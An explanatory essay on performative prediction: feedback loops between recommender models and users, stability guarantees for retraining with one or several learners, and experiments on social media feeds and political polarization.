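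*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every model is stable. In a music-service version, the model predicts that a user with characteristic x will listen for θx hours, and users then listen for θx hours on average, whatever θ is. Every model's predictions are correct on average, so retraining keeps whichever model the operator started with. The loop can therefore be stable whether people end up listening for one hour or five. With a finite sample, each retraining would shift θ by a small random error, and nothing in the loop would correct the shift.

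### A guarantee for any population

Some populations have no stable model. In the full-scale version of the earlier cutoff example, from Perdomo and colleagues, the population is at 1 if θ is at most ½ and at 0 if θ is higher. An operator who retrains with the squared loss therefore switches θ between 0 and 1 forever.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the example, the operator could choose ½ or a number just above ½ with equal probability. The population is then equally likely to be at 1 or at 0. The average loss is about ¼, and no fixed model can do noticeably better.

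The main theorem gives a way to find a stable mixture. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight, on the same data. If the average regret per round is r, an equal mixture of all the models deployed so far is stable to within r, on average over the random draws of data. The average regret of a no-regret algorithm shrinks to zero, so its mixture gets as close to stability as the operator likes.

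The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed model and splits the difference in their expected losses into two parts. One part is the difference in their losses on the data the operator observed, which is at most r by the definition of regret. The other part is sampling error. The operator chooses each model before seeing that round's data, so the error in each round has mean zero whatever happened earlier, and so does the total error.

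Neither part of the argument requires knowing how people respond. No-regret algorithms work even against an opponent who sees the model and picks the most damaging data, and a population that reacts to predictions can't do more damage than that opponent.

Many operators may already use suitable algorithms. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each new data point, has no regret if the loss is convex. Retraining on all the data collected so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. For the squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem's bound for this kind of retraining is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on only the latest round doesn't qualify, because in the alternating example it has a loss of 1 in every round, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of ¼.

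If the operator in that example starts at 0 and retrains on all past data, the models are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. (They approach ½ from above, not from below as in the paper's formula.) The updates shrink towards zero, so the model appears to be settling, but the population keeps jumping from one end of the scale to the other because every second model is slightly above ½.

The same proof covers the version for populations with memory, in which a sequence of models only has to match the best fixed model in hindsight. The sampling errors still average to zero, whatever the earlier models were. The proof also covers several learners at once.

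### Runaway retraining and runaway populations

The paper concludes that common algorithms such as gradient descent "are naturally stabilizing and prevent runaway feedback loops". The runaway loop it describes is one in which an operator keeps updating a model because it no longer fits the data. In its strongest form, the conclusion implies that to prevent such a loop, an operator using ordinary learning methods doesn't have to measure sensitivity, avoid cutoffs or find out how long people remember. But a population can move far without the model ever fitting badly.

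As an example that is not from the paper, suppose taste runs from 0 to 1 and every listener starts at 0. In each of T rounds, the service's recommendations raise everyone's taste by 1/T, and nobody drifts back. The model predicts that taste will be the same as in the previous round, so its squared error is 1/T² each time. The best fixed model in hindsight predicts about ½, and its average squared error is about 1/12.

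With T = 1,000, the model's squared error is one millionth, compared with 0.083 for the best fixed model. The sequence is stable by a wide margin and nobody moves by more than 0.001 in a round, yet the population crosses the entire scale. If the service reversed direction whenever the population reached an end of the scale, the population could go back and forth forever and the sequence would still be stable.

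Predicting the previous round's value isn't a no-regret algorithm in general, but algorithms that have no regret allow the same drift. With the paper's step sizes, gradient descent stays within about 0.03 of the population over the 1,000 rounds. Retraining on all past data tracks it much less closely, predicting about 0.5 when taste has reached 1. But its average squared error is about 1/12, roughly the same as the best fixed model's, so it counts as stable too.

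A fixed model is an easy benchmark when the population is moving. Lee and Zrnic use a stricter one, comparing the learner with a sequence of models that changes over time. In this example, that comparison would show that retraining on all past data predicts poorly. But the model that follows the population closely would still do well, with squared errors that total only 0.001 over all 1,000 rounds, because the comparison measures prediction error and not how far people have moved.

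However, the choice of algorithm can make a large difference if people's movement depends on the prediction. Suppose the service recommends songs slightly more electronic than it predicts each listener likes, and taste always ends up 0.001 above the prediction. The table compares the population's total movement after 1,000 rounds in this case and in the original one.

| Learning method | Taste rises by 0.001 every round | Taste ends up 0.001 above the prediction |
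|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Retraining on all past rounds | 1.00 | 0.008 |

When people follow the predictions, a model that learns more slowly also moves them more slowly. This is probably the best argument that common algorithms restrain drift. But the restraint comes from the shrinking updates rather than from stability, since all six cases in the table are stable to within 0.001 while the total movement ranges from 0.008 to the whole scale. Shrinking updates also only delay the drift, because gradient descent would still take the population across the scale in about 250,000 rounds. A service that relies mostly on recent data, to keep up with changing tastes, would behave more like the first row.

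### When a single stable model is out of reach

An operator may not want to keep switching at random among old models. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when the contraction factor ρ is above 1.

Their proof takes any continuous rule F that turns one model into another and constructs a population for which retraining moves each model θ a small share λ of the way to F(θ). A model is stable exactly when F leaves it unchanged. A fast method for finding stable models would therefore also quickly find these fixed points for any F, which computer scientists already knew to be hard. A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1 but makes small errors in θ harder to detect, so the result for ρ barely above 1 applies only to precise answers.

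Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the number of retraining rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. If the number doubled with each parameter, a model with 30 parameters would need about a billion rounds. The researchers built these worst cases for the proof, and real listeners may respond much more simply. A fast algorithm also exists for a narrow band above ρ = 1.

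Mixtures avoid this difficulty, but the no-regret method may need many deployments to find one. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For the squared loss, the bound above guarantees stability to within 0.01 only after about 760 rounds, which would take more than twenty years at three dozen releases a year.

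Farina and Perdomo, who also proved the no-regret result, reduce the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/α), where d is the number of parameters and α is the permitted gap from exact stability. From each deployment, the operator learns the average slope of the loss and can then discard a large part of the remaining range of models. After enough deployments, the operator calculates how often to use each model, without deploying any more. When α is small, no method can use far fewer deployments in the worst case.

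The alternating population shows how this works with one parameter. The operator deploys ½, finds the population at 1 and searches higher. At ¾ the population is at 0, so the operator tries lower values, ⅝ and then 9/16. After ten deployments, the remaining range is less than a thousandth wide, and the operator can mix ½ equally with a model just above it. This mixture is almost exactly stable, but each random choice between the two nearly identical models can move the population from one end of the scale to the other.

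If ρ is at most 1 and the usual assumptions about the loss hold, the operator doesn't need to keep randomising. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of the models in a mixture found by their method is also stable, to within the same gap. The number of deployments doesn't increase as ρ approaches 1, whereas ordinary retraining gets slower. In the alternating example, the average would be about ½, which isn't stable. The result doesn't cover that example because the population jumps at the cutoff and so has no finite ρ.

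The guarantee requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a non-convex loss where, whichever mixture the operator chooses, some fixed model beats it by at least ¼. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to recommenders built on neural networks. They also leave open whether their faster method can be adapted to populations with memory.

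### Stable models with the highest loss

A stable model can also be the worst possible one by the operator's own measure, performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues showed that in some cases stable models have nearly the lowest possible risk, but Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest possible risk.

They place the population at z = εθ and use the loss

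−βθz + γθ²/2.

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. If θ can range from −1 to 1, the risk is lowest at the ends, where the population is at −0.75 or 0.75. Retraining converges to the highest-risk model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The difference in risk between this model and the best one grows without bound as the range of allowed models widens.

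If the baseline is the population under θ = 0, drift is zero under the model with the highest risk and as large as the permitted range allows under the models with the lowest risk. A regulator who wanted to limit drift would therefore prefer the highest-risk model, which the operator has most reason to reject.

Accurate probabilities don't rule out high risk either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes an event whose probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is at most ½, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between ½ and a number just above ½ is right on average, since the event happens about half the time. The forecasts can pass any calibration test that doesn't sharply distinguish two almost equal numbers, and the data may make it look as though they have no influence. But they explain none of the variation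 in outcomes, and their average squared loss, about 0.25, is the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of only 0.01, because the outcome then matches the forecast 99% of the time.

Lower risk can also go with less movement, as it did in the coin model when people resisted predictions. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the population's average stays at μ, but its standard deviation is εθ, so a higher prediction spreads people further apart. Take μ = 1 and ε = 1, so that everyone would be at 1 if the prediction were 0. The stable model predicts 1, which is the correct average, and produces a standard deviation of 1. The optimal model predicts ½, which is below the average but halves both the standard deviation and the performative risk.

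## What happens when several learners act on the same users?

A person who uses a music service probably also uses a video service, a social network and some online shops. Each service learns from behaviour that the others have influenced, so their combined effect can exceed a limit that each one stays within.

The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose n services predict the same outcome y, such as interest in a style of music, and each adds 0.1 times its prediction to that outcome:

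y = 1 + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ).

The 1 is the original signal, the value y would have without any predictions. Every service retrains each round with squared loss, so its next prediction is the latest value of y. If retraining settles, all the predictions equal y, which gives y = 1/(1 − 0.1n).

| Services | Combined influence | Long-run value of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
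| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | no limit |

With ten services, y could settle only if it equaled 1 + y, which is impossible, so it rises by 1 every round. If the original signal were 0.001, y would rise by 0.001 per round, and a cap of 0.001 per step would never stop the rise.

A regulator who tested any one of these services alone would find that it amplifies the signal 1.11 times. Its contraction factor would be 0.1, far below the threshold of 1, so all ten services would pass. Together, nine of them amplify the signal tenfold, and adding an identical tenth makes the amplification unlimited.

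### Conditions on all the learners together

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several learners. One of their examples is a set of mapping apps whose route forecasts jointly affect travel times, which all the apps then observe. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if

√(Σ (β_iε_i/γ_i)²) < 1,

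where β_i and γ_i are the smoothness and strong convexity of learner i's loss. The proof applies the argument for a single learner to each of them, then combines the results by squaring them, adding them up and taking the root.

The sensitivity ε_i in this condition measures how strongly learner i's data respond to all the models jointly, not just to learner i's own. In the example, if all n predictions rise by 1, the set of models moves a distance of √n and y rises by 0.1n, so ε_i is 0.1√n. For the squared loss β_i = γ_i, so the left-hand side is √(n × 0.01n), or 0.1n. The condition therefore first fails at ten services, the same number at which retraining stops settling. Someone who mistakenly used 0.1 for each ε_i, the figure from separate tests, would get 0.1√n and approve up to 99 services.

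One number per learner doesn't show which learners influence which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the most that learner i's best fit can move per unit of change in learner j's model. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which each round multiplies a gap in the long run, is below 1. In the ten-service example, every entry is 0.1 and the spectral radius is again 0.1n. But suppose nine services form a ring in which each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.5. Narang and colleagues' condition gives 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, which is too large to guarantee convergence, but the spectral radius is 0.5, so retraining does converge.

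Both conditions ignore the direction of influence. If five of the ten services raised y by 0.1 times their predictions and the other five lowered it by the same amount, the effects would cancel and y would stay at 1. The value for each condition would still be 1, so neither would offer a guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore warn that failing their test does not show that a system is unstable.

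People's interests can shift a lot even when the spectral radius is below one. Suppose four services form a chain. The first predicts a signal of 1, and each of the others has users whose interest is three times the previous service's prediction. Influence never returns to an earlier service, so the spectral radius is zero and retraining settles within a few rounds, with interest among the fourth service's users at 27.

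Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which no learning method can avoid a steady loss for a certain time. Each case has two possible environments whose stable models lie far apart, and noise hides which environment is real. If the spectral radius is 1.01, the guaranteed loss lasts for 50 rounds, and pooling all the learners' data would not shorten this period. Other systems above the threshold may be easier to learn. The loss in these cases does not measure drift, because learners who left all their models at zero would incur it without influencing the population at all.

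### Oscillation and chaos

In the ten-service example, a higher prediction raises the outcome. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies the opposite case, in which a higher prediction lowers the outcome. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be congested avoid it, so the forecast turns out too high. In the model, all learners predict the same outcome, and each learner i lowers that outcome by λ_i times its prediction. The sum of the λ_i is the collective influence, L.

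Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among the features it uses. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how the prediction error would change if that weight changed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A learning rate η controls how far the weights move. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the learners converge to the stable models if their learning rates are small enough. They also prove that, for learners with two features and a common learning rate, every fixed rate has a level of collective influence, called the carrying capacity, beyond which the system can be chaotic. This influence can come from a few powerful learners or many weak ones, so adding enough learners can make the system chaotic however small their learning rate.

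In their simulation, a learner splits its weight between two features. The stable weight on the first is 0.7. If p is the current weight on the first feature, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

exp(−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)).

With η = 0.05, the number in front of (p − 0.7) is simply −(1 + L). For weights close to 0.7, the rule then multiplies the gap between p and 0.7 by about

1 − 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + L) = 1 − 0.21(1 + L)

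in each round. When L is 2, this is 0.37, and the weight approaches 0.7 from one side. When L is 6, it is −0.47, so the weight overshoots each time but by less and less. Once L passes about 8.5, the factor falls below −1, every overshoot is larger than the last, and the weight no longer settles at 0.7.

With L = 10, the same rule leads to a regular alternation between weights of about 0.9 and 0.5. Piliouras and Yu report chaos at L = 14. Starting from 0.20, the weight goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles into a pattern. Their formal definition of chaos requires an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. The chaos persisted when the learners estimated the direction of improvement from small samples.

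This failure differs from the one in the ten-service example. The weights must stay between 0 and 1, so the population swings back and forth within limits instead of drifting ever further one way. A regulator who cared only about the distance from a baseline might accept the swings, but people affected by an unpredictable service might not.

The remedy also differs. If the ten services lowered y instead of raising it, y would alternate between 1 and 0. With twenty services, the swings would grow. But if each service moved its model only halfway to the best fit in each round, y would settle at ⅓ even with twenty. Slower learning doesn't stabilise y when the services' influence is self-reinforcing. With eleven such services, full retraining multiplies each rise in y by 1.1 per round, and halfway retraining multiplies it by 1.05. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest this kind of damped retraining to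 stabilise systems with several learners. It would counter oscillation, but in their examples above the threshold, influence reinforces itself, so damping would only slow the growth.

The kind of influence recommenders have depends on the users. Under mere exposure, recommendations from several services would reinforce each other. Boredom would have the opposite effect, since a listener who is tired of a song after hearing it on one service presumably doesn't want it on another.

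### Stability without a joint condition

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a theorem that holds for any number of learners and requires no joint conditions on them. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, an equal mixture of all the rounds so far is stable to within the largest average regret of any learner. As with one learner, this holds however people respond. The paper points out that the condition of Narang and colleagues, by contrast, gets harder to meet as the number of learners grows.

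The mixture consists of whole rounds, each with the models that all the learners deployed at that time. To reproduce it, the learners would have to draw the same past round together. If each drew separately from its own old models, they could produce combinations that never occurred and data that none of them had seen. Competitors would have little reason to coordinate. Even without coordination, the theorem implies that no learner would have done much better over the rounds already played by using any one fixed model throughout.

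This does not limit how far the services have moved people. The theorem requires bounded losses, so suppose the ten services cannot predict more than 100. Because y is always 1 above their common prediction, gradient descent raises the predictions until they reach 100 and y reaches 101. The predictions stay there because 100 is the permitted value closest to 101. This outcome is stable by the theorem's definition, even though y is 101 times the original signal. If the maximum were 1,000, the outcome would also be stable, with y at 1,001 times the original signal.

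### When competition divides the users

The ten services act on the same people. Several researchers have studied what happens when people instead divide themselves among services, as they might in a market.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model groups of users who spend more time on the services that predict them better, while each service retrains on whoever uses it. Under broad assumptions, the total loss over all groups never rises. The stable outcomes are almost always segmented, meaning that each group uses only one service. (Exceptions require two services to be equally good, and the best possible, for the same group.)

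Adding services also tends to reduce the total loss, although predictions can get worse for some groups. Dean and colleagues found both effects in a simulation with 50 groups, where they began with two services and repeatedly split one in half. They contrast this with earlier work in which a single learner can neglect a minority until its members leave.

Specialisation also has drawbacks. In experiments in *Competing AI* (2020), competition made each recommender worse for a randomly chosen user. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, explain that a service can get stuck because it gets no data from the users it serves badly, so it can't learn to serve them better. In their model, each user follows a fixed loyalty with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss. If τ is at least ½, a service can fit its loyal users perfectly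 but do arbitrarily badly on the whole population, even when a single model could serve everyone well.

Their remedy is to let a service query its competitors' models and train partly on their predictions. They prove that this limits the service's loss on the whole population if the competitors are informative enough, for example if one is a known market leader. They assume that people's tastes don't change. If tastes did change, services that learned from each other's predictions might come to recommend the same things, which would make their influences more likely to add up than to cancel.

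The model of Dean and colleagues also fixes the data within each group, so a falling total loss shows only that people have found services that suit them, not that division reduces drift. Suppose that a service's influence on a person is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a listener leaves nine of the ten services and spends all her time on the remaining one, its influence on her rises from 0.1 to 1, and her interest again grows without limit. Division would limit the amplification to 1.11 only if she spent no more time on the remaining service, or if the extra time had no effect.

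If listeners are divided among services so that each gets all her recommendations from one, a test of that service alone would measure the recommendations' full influence on her. The division can also change the direction of drift, since listeners with different services may move apart. An average over the whole population would not show this movement, just as it did not show the listeners' split into two groups at 0.2 and 0.8.

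*Influencing Bandits* (2024) includes a preliminary study that combines competition with changing tastes. Two recommenders act to shape the preferences of two types of user, who choose between the recommenders according to how popular each is among users of their own type. In one simulation, the same recommender came to dominate among both types, and the type of user it favoured became the majority. In another, each recommender dominated one type. The recommenders were designed only to shape preferences, not to gain popularity, but the two outcomes still show that competition between services does not necessarily keep a population near where it started.

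### Do competitors steer less than a monopoly?

Competition gives services less reason to steer people deliberately. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable points, where each learner ignores its own effect on the data, from Nash equilibria, where each accounts for that effect but treats the other learners' models as fixed.

The coin model from the theory of a single learner makes it possible to calculate the difference. Suppose four services predict whether listeners will play a song, and the true probability is

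½ + 0.1X + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄)X,

where X is +1 for one group of listeners and −1 for the other. If the predictions had no effect, 60% of the first group would play the song.

| Behaviour of the services | θ of each service | Share of the first group that plays the song |
|---|---|---|
| All retrain | 0.167 | 66.7% |
| Each steers on its own | 0.200 | 68.0% |
| One owner steers all four | 0.500 | 80.0% |

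Steering makes listeners easier to predict, which benefits all four services. A service that steers alone bears the full loss from its overconfident forecasts but counts only its own gain, so it steers little. A common owner counts the gain to all four, so it has more reason to steer. Dean and colleagues mention related work finding that monopolies have more performative power and leave individuals worse off.

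In this example, competition does nothing to prevent the drift from ordinary retraining. Four competing services that only retrain raise the share from 60% to 66.7%, and a common owner who retrained all four without steering would raise it by the same amount. One service that only retrained, operating alone, would raise it to just 61.1%.

### Who could keep a shared limit?

If the services in the first example may amplify the signal by at most 25%, their combined influence can be at most 0.2. Ten equal services could then have 0.02 each, a fifth of what they have now. If an eleventh entered the market, the other ten would have to reduce their influence further, or the eleventh could have none. If nine services complied and the tenth had an influence of 0.5, the signal would still more than triple, and a user of the compliant services could not tell which service was responsible.

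No single service would have much reason to act first. Mahrous and Di Pietro propose several remedies, including a penalty that pulls a model towards a fixed reference. Suppose the penalty is strong enough to halve a service's predictions. If all ten services add it, y settles at 2. If only one does, y settles at 20, and that service predicts 10 while its nine competitors correctly predict 20. That service has made an unlimited drift finite, but its users see the worst predictions in the market and may leave.

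A fair division of the limit would also depend on how the services influence each other. Suppose one large service and each of nine small ones influence each other with a strength of 0.4, while the small ones have no effect on each other. The spectral radius of the influence matrix is 0.4 × √9 = 1.2, so retraining may not settle. Removing a small service lowers it only to 1.13, while removing the large one lowers it to zero. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023) likewise relates changes in the learners' equilibrium models to how central each learner is in the network.

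An average over learners can hide the problem completely. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (2022) studies learners that cooperate to reach a common model, and its convergence bound uses their average sensitivity. An average may suit services with separate users, but when services share users, as in the first example, the average influence of a service is 0.1 whether there is one service or a hundred.

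Step caps have the same weakness. For the listener who loses a tenth of any displacement each day, a cap of 0.001 per interaction gives a ceiling of about 0.1 with ten interactions a day, but close to the whole scale with a hundred. If she spreads a hundred daily interactions evenly over ten services, each service records only ten and would calculate the lower ceiling. The higher ceiling applies, because the pushes from all ten services add up while her rate of recovery stays the same.

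Total drift can still be limited if each service keeps its model within a fixed range. In a population without memory, drift is then at most the sum of each service's sensitivity times the width of its range. If the ten services must keep their predictions between 1 and 1.5, y can vary by at most 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though unrestricted retraining would never settle. Each service could check that it stayed within its range without information about its competitors, but somebody would still have to add up the contributions, set the ranges and revise them when a new service arrived. A regulator could do this for the services it knew about. Software on the user's device might count exposures across all services, though the count wouldn't show how much each exposure changed the person.

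The services could also hold the limit by agreement, and Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that coordination might shift the threshold. But coordination could also make drift worse. If four services coordinated to improve their forecasts, they would behave like the common owner in the coin model, and 80% of the first group would play the song instead of 68%.

Nobody appears to have measured how influence accumulates across real platforms. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* uses data from ride-share companies, but only in a partly synthetic example. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave estimating the spectral radius of a real system, and testing whether it predicts instability, to future work. They expect this to be difficult because each entry of the matrix describes how one learner would respond if another deployed a different model. Observing that the models change together isn't enough, since a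 hit song can raise every music service's predictions at once without any of them influencing the others.

An experiment by a single service could also give the wrong answer. Suppose one of nine services in the first example raises its prediction by 1 and keeps it there. y rises by 0.1 while the other eight keep their models fixed. If they retrain on the changed behaviour, y eventually rises by 0.5. A test that ended before the competitors retrained would miss four fifths of the effect. A longer test on 1% of users would miss about as much, because the competitors train on everyone and their models would hardly react to so few people.

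## What do experiments with real users show about effects that build up?

An experiment can show effects building up only if it measures people several times during the exposure. To show whether the effects fade, it has to measure people again after the exposure ends. Most experiments on recommenders and social media feeds compare two groups once, at the end. They can show that a feed changes people, but not whether the change would build up or fade in the long run.

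### One week of reordered posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2024, American users installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and could then reorder them for seven. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a random half. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added such posts instead.

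The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that barely exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

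Each post had a tiny effect. The extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, or 76 over the week. If every post contributed equally and the effects didn't wear off, each one lowered warmth by about 0.03 degrees, or 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cap of 0.001 per step would have allowed all of them.

The effect of keeping the altered feed in place for years would depend on the return rate. The table assumes that the feed with fewer hostile posts pushes people by the same amount every day and they lose a fixed share of the accumulated shift each day. Every row matches the observed shift of 2.11 degrees after seven days.

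| Share of the shift lost per day | Push per day (degrees) | Eventual shift (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 31 |
| none | 0.30 | end of the scale |

The last three rows have fairly similar daily pushes but different eventual shifts. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists, so we can't tell from their result which row is closest to the truth.

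Piccardi and colleagues did find a possible sign that effects on people's emotions fade. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 4), and people who saw more reported increases of about the same size. A survey after the experiment found no significant differences, and the researchers conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the previous week. Someone who had been angrier all week could have said so even after calming down, so the survey may have found no differences because its question was less sensitive.

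### Switching a feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on the same platform, run in the summer of 2023. X's chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, while its algorithmic feed reordered posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had used the chronological feed before, so the researchers could separately estimate the effects of starting to use the algorithm and of stopping.

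Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of attitudes to policies and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching did not measurably change their party identification or their hostility towards the other party.

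Leaving the algorithmic feed did not reverse the effect. People who left differed from those who stayed by 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A permanent influence from the algorithm, meaning κ = 0, would not by itself produce this result. In the simple model, with a steady push and a fixed return rate, the difference between two groups depends only on the pushes that one group received and the other didn't. For any κ, then, seven weeks without the algorithm should have as large an effect as seven weeks with it, in the opposite direction. Even if κ were zero, the people who stayed on the algorithm would keep drifting while those who left it stopped. The simple model must therefore be wrong for at least one of the groups.

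Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people start following while the algorithm is on. Of the users who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the study tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because of these choices, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still receives much of the content it introduced. If this explanation is right, attitudes might quickly return to what they were if that content disappeared.

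Alternatively, long-term users may already have moved as far as the algorithm would take them and stayed there. Exposure without adaptation would produce this pattern, and κ would then be close to zero. The two groups may also respond differently, since users had chosen their original feeds themselves. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in traits such as a desire for control.

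Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it doesn't show directly whether the shift of 0.12 would have lasted.

### Removing content after years of use

The best-known earlier experiments tested only the effect of removing algorithmic feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

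A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced the number of posts from politically like-minded sources. It studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. Like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility towards the other party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

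This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third does not quickly make people less polarized. But the change may have been mild for many users, since political posts made up only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. People also partly compensated by engaging with a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them.

It is weaker evidence about slow drift, because it could not rule out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If an effect of that size recurred every three months and nothing faded, it would add up to 0.4 standard deviations in a year and 2 in five years. Also, if Gauthier and colleagues are right about the asymmetry, taking content away from established users may have no effect even if introducing it did.

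Leaving a platform is a larger change because it also removes content from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the effect didn't meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the idea that attitudes can move back once the content is gone, but they don't show how fast.

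### Short sessions of video

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

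The recommendations influenced what people watched. For example, the slanted version lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points. But it rarely affected opinions, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions shifted significantly in only one of the three experiments, by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout.

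These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few sessions of slanted recommendations radicalize most viewers. They are much less informative about a step cap. The smallest shifts that the first three experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have missed a shift of 0.015 over five videos. That shift amounts to 0.003 per video, three times a cap of 0.001. If the effects did not fade, about 330 such videos would move a viewer across the whole scale.

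Larger samples would not easily solve this problem. Five videos at a cap of 0.001 can shift opinion by at most 0.005, which is a quarter of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, detecting a shift that small would take about sixteen times as many people. Liu and colleagues report that their samples were close to the largest they could recruit for such long sessions. They also say that months or years of exposure could still have the effects that critics fear.

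### How much do people choose for themselves?

A person may watch more and more partisan videos because of their own choices rather than the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American internet users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations.

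On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it hardly changed over the 60 videos. The researchers caution that the moderating effect they found applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of borderline content.

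Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite studies that followed real users over many months. On average, these users did not watch more radical videos over time, and what they watched closely matched what they read elsewhere online. This evidence covers the longest period of any discussed here, and it is hard to reconcile with the models in which every user's interests keep growing. It fits better with drift that levels off, because users who had already reached a ceiling of δ/κ would also show no further increase.

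Neither kind of study measures how much recommendations change a person's taste. Automated accounts have no taste to change. Many of the real viewers had presumably used YouTube for years before the researchers recorded their choices, so a baseline that treats those choices as the viewers' own preferences includes any earlier drift.

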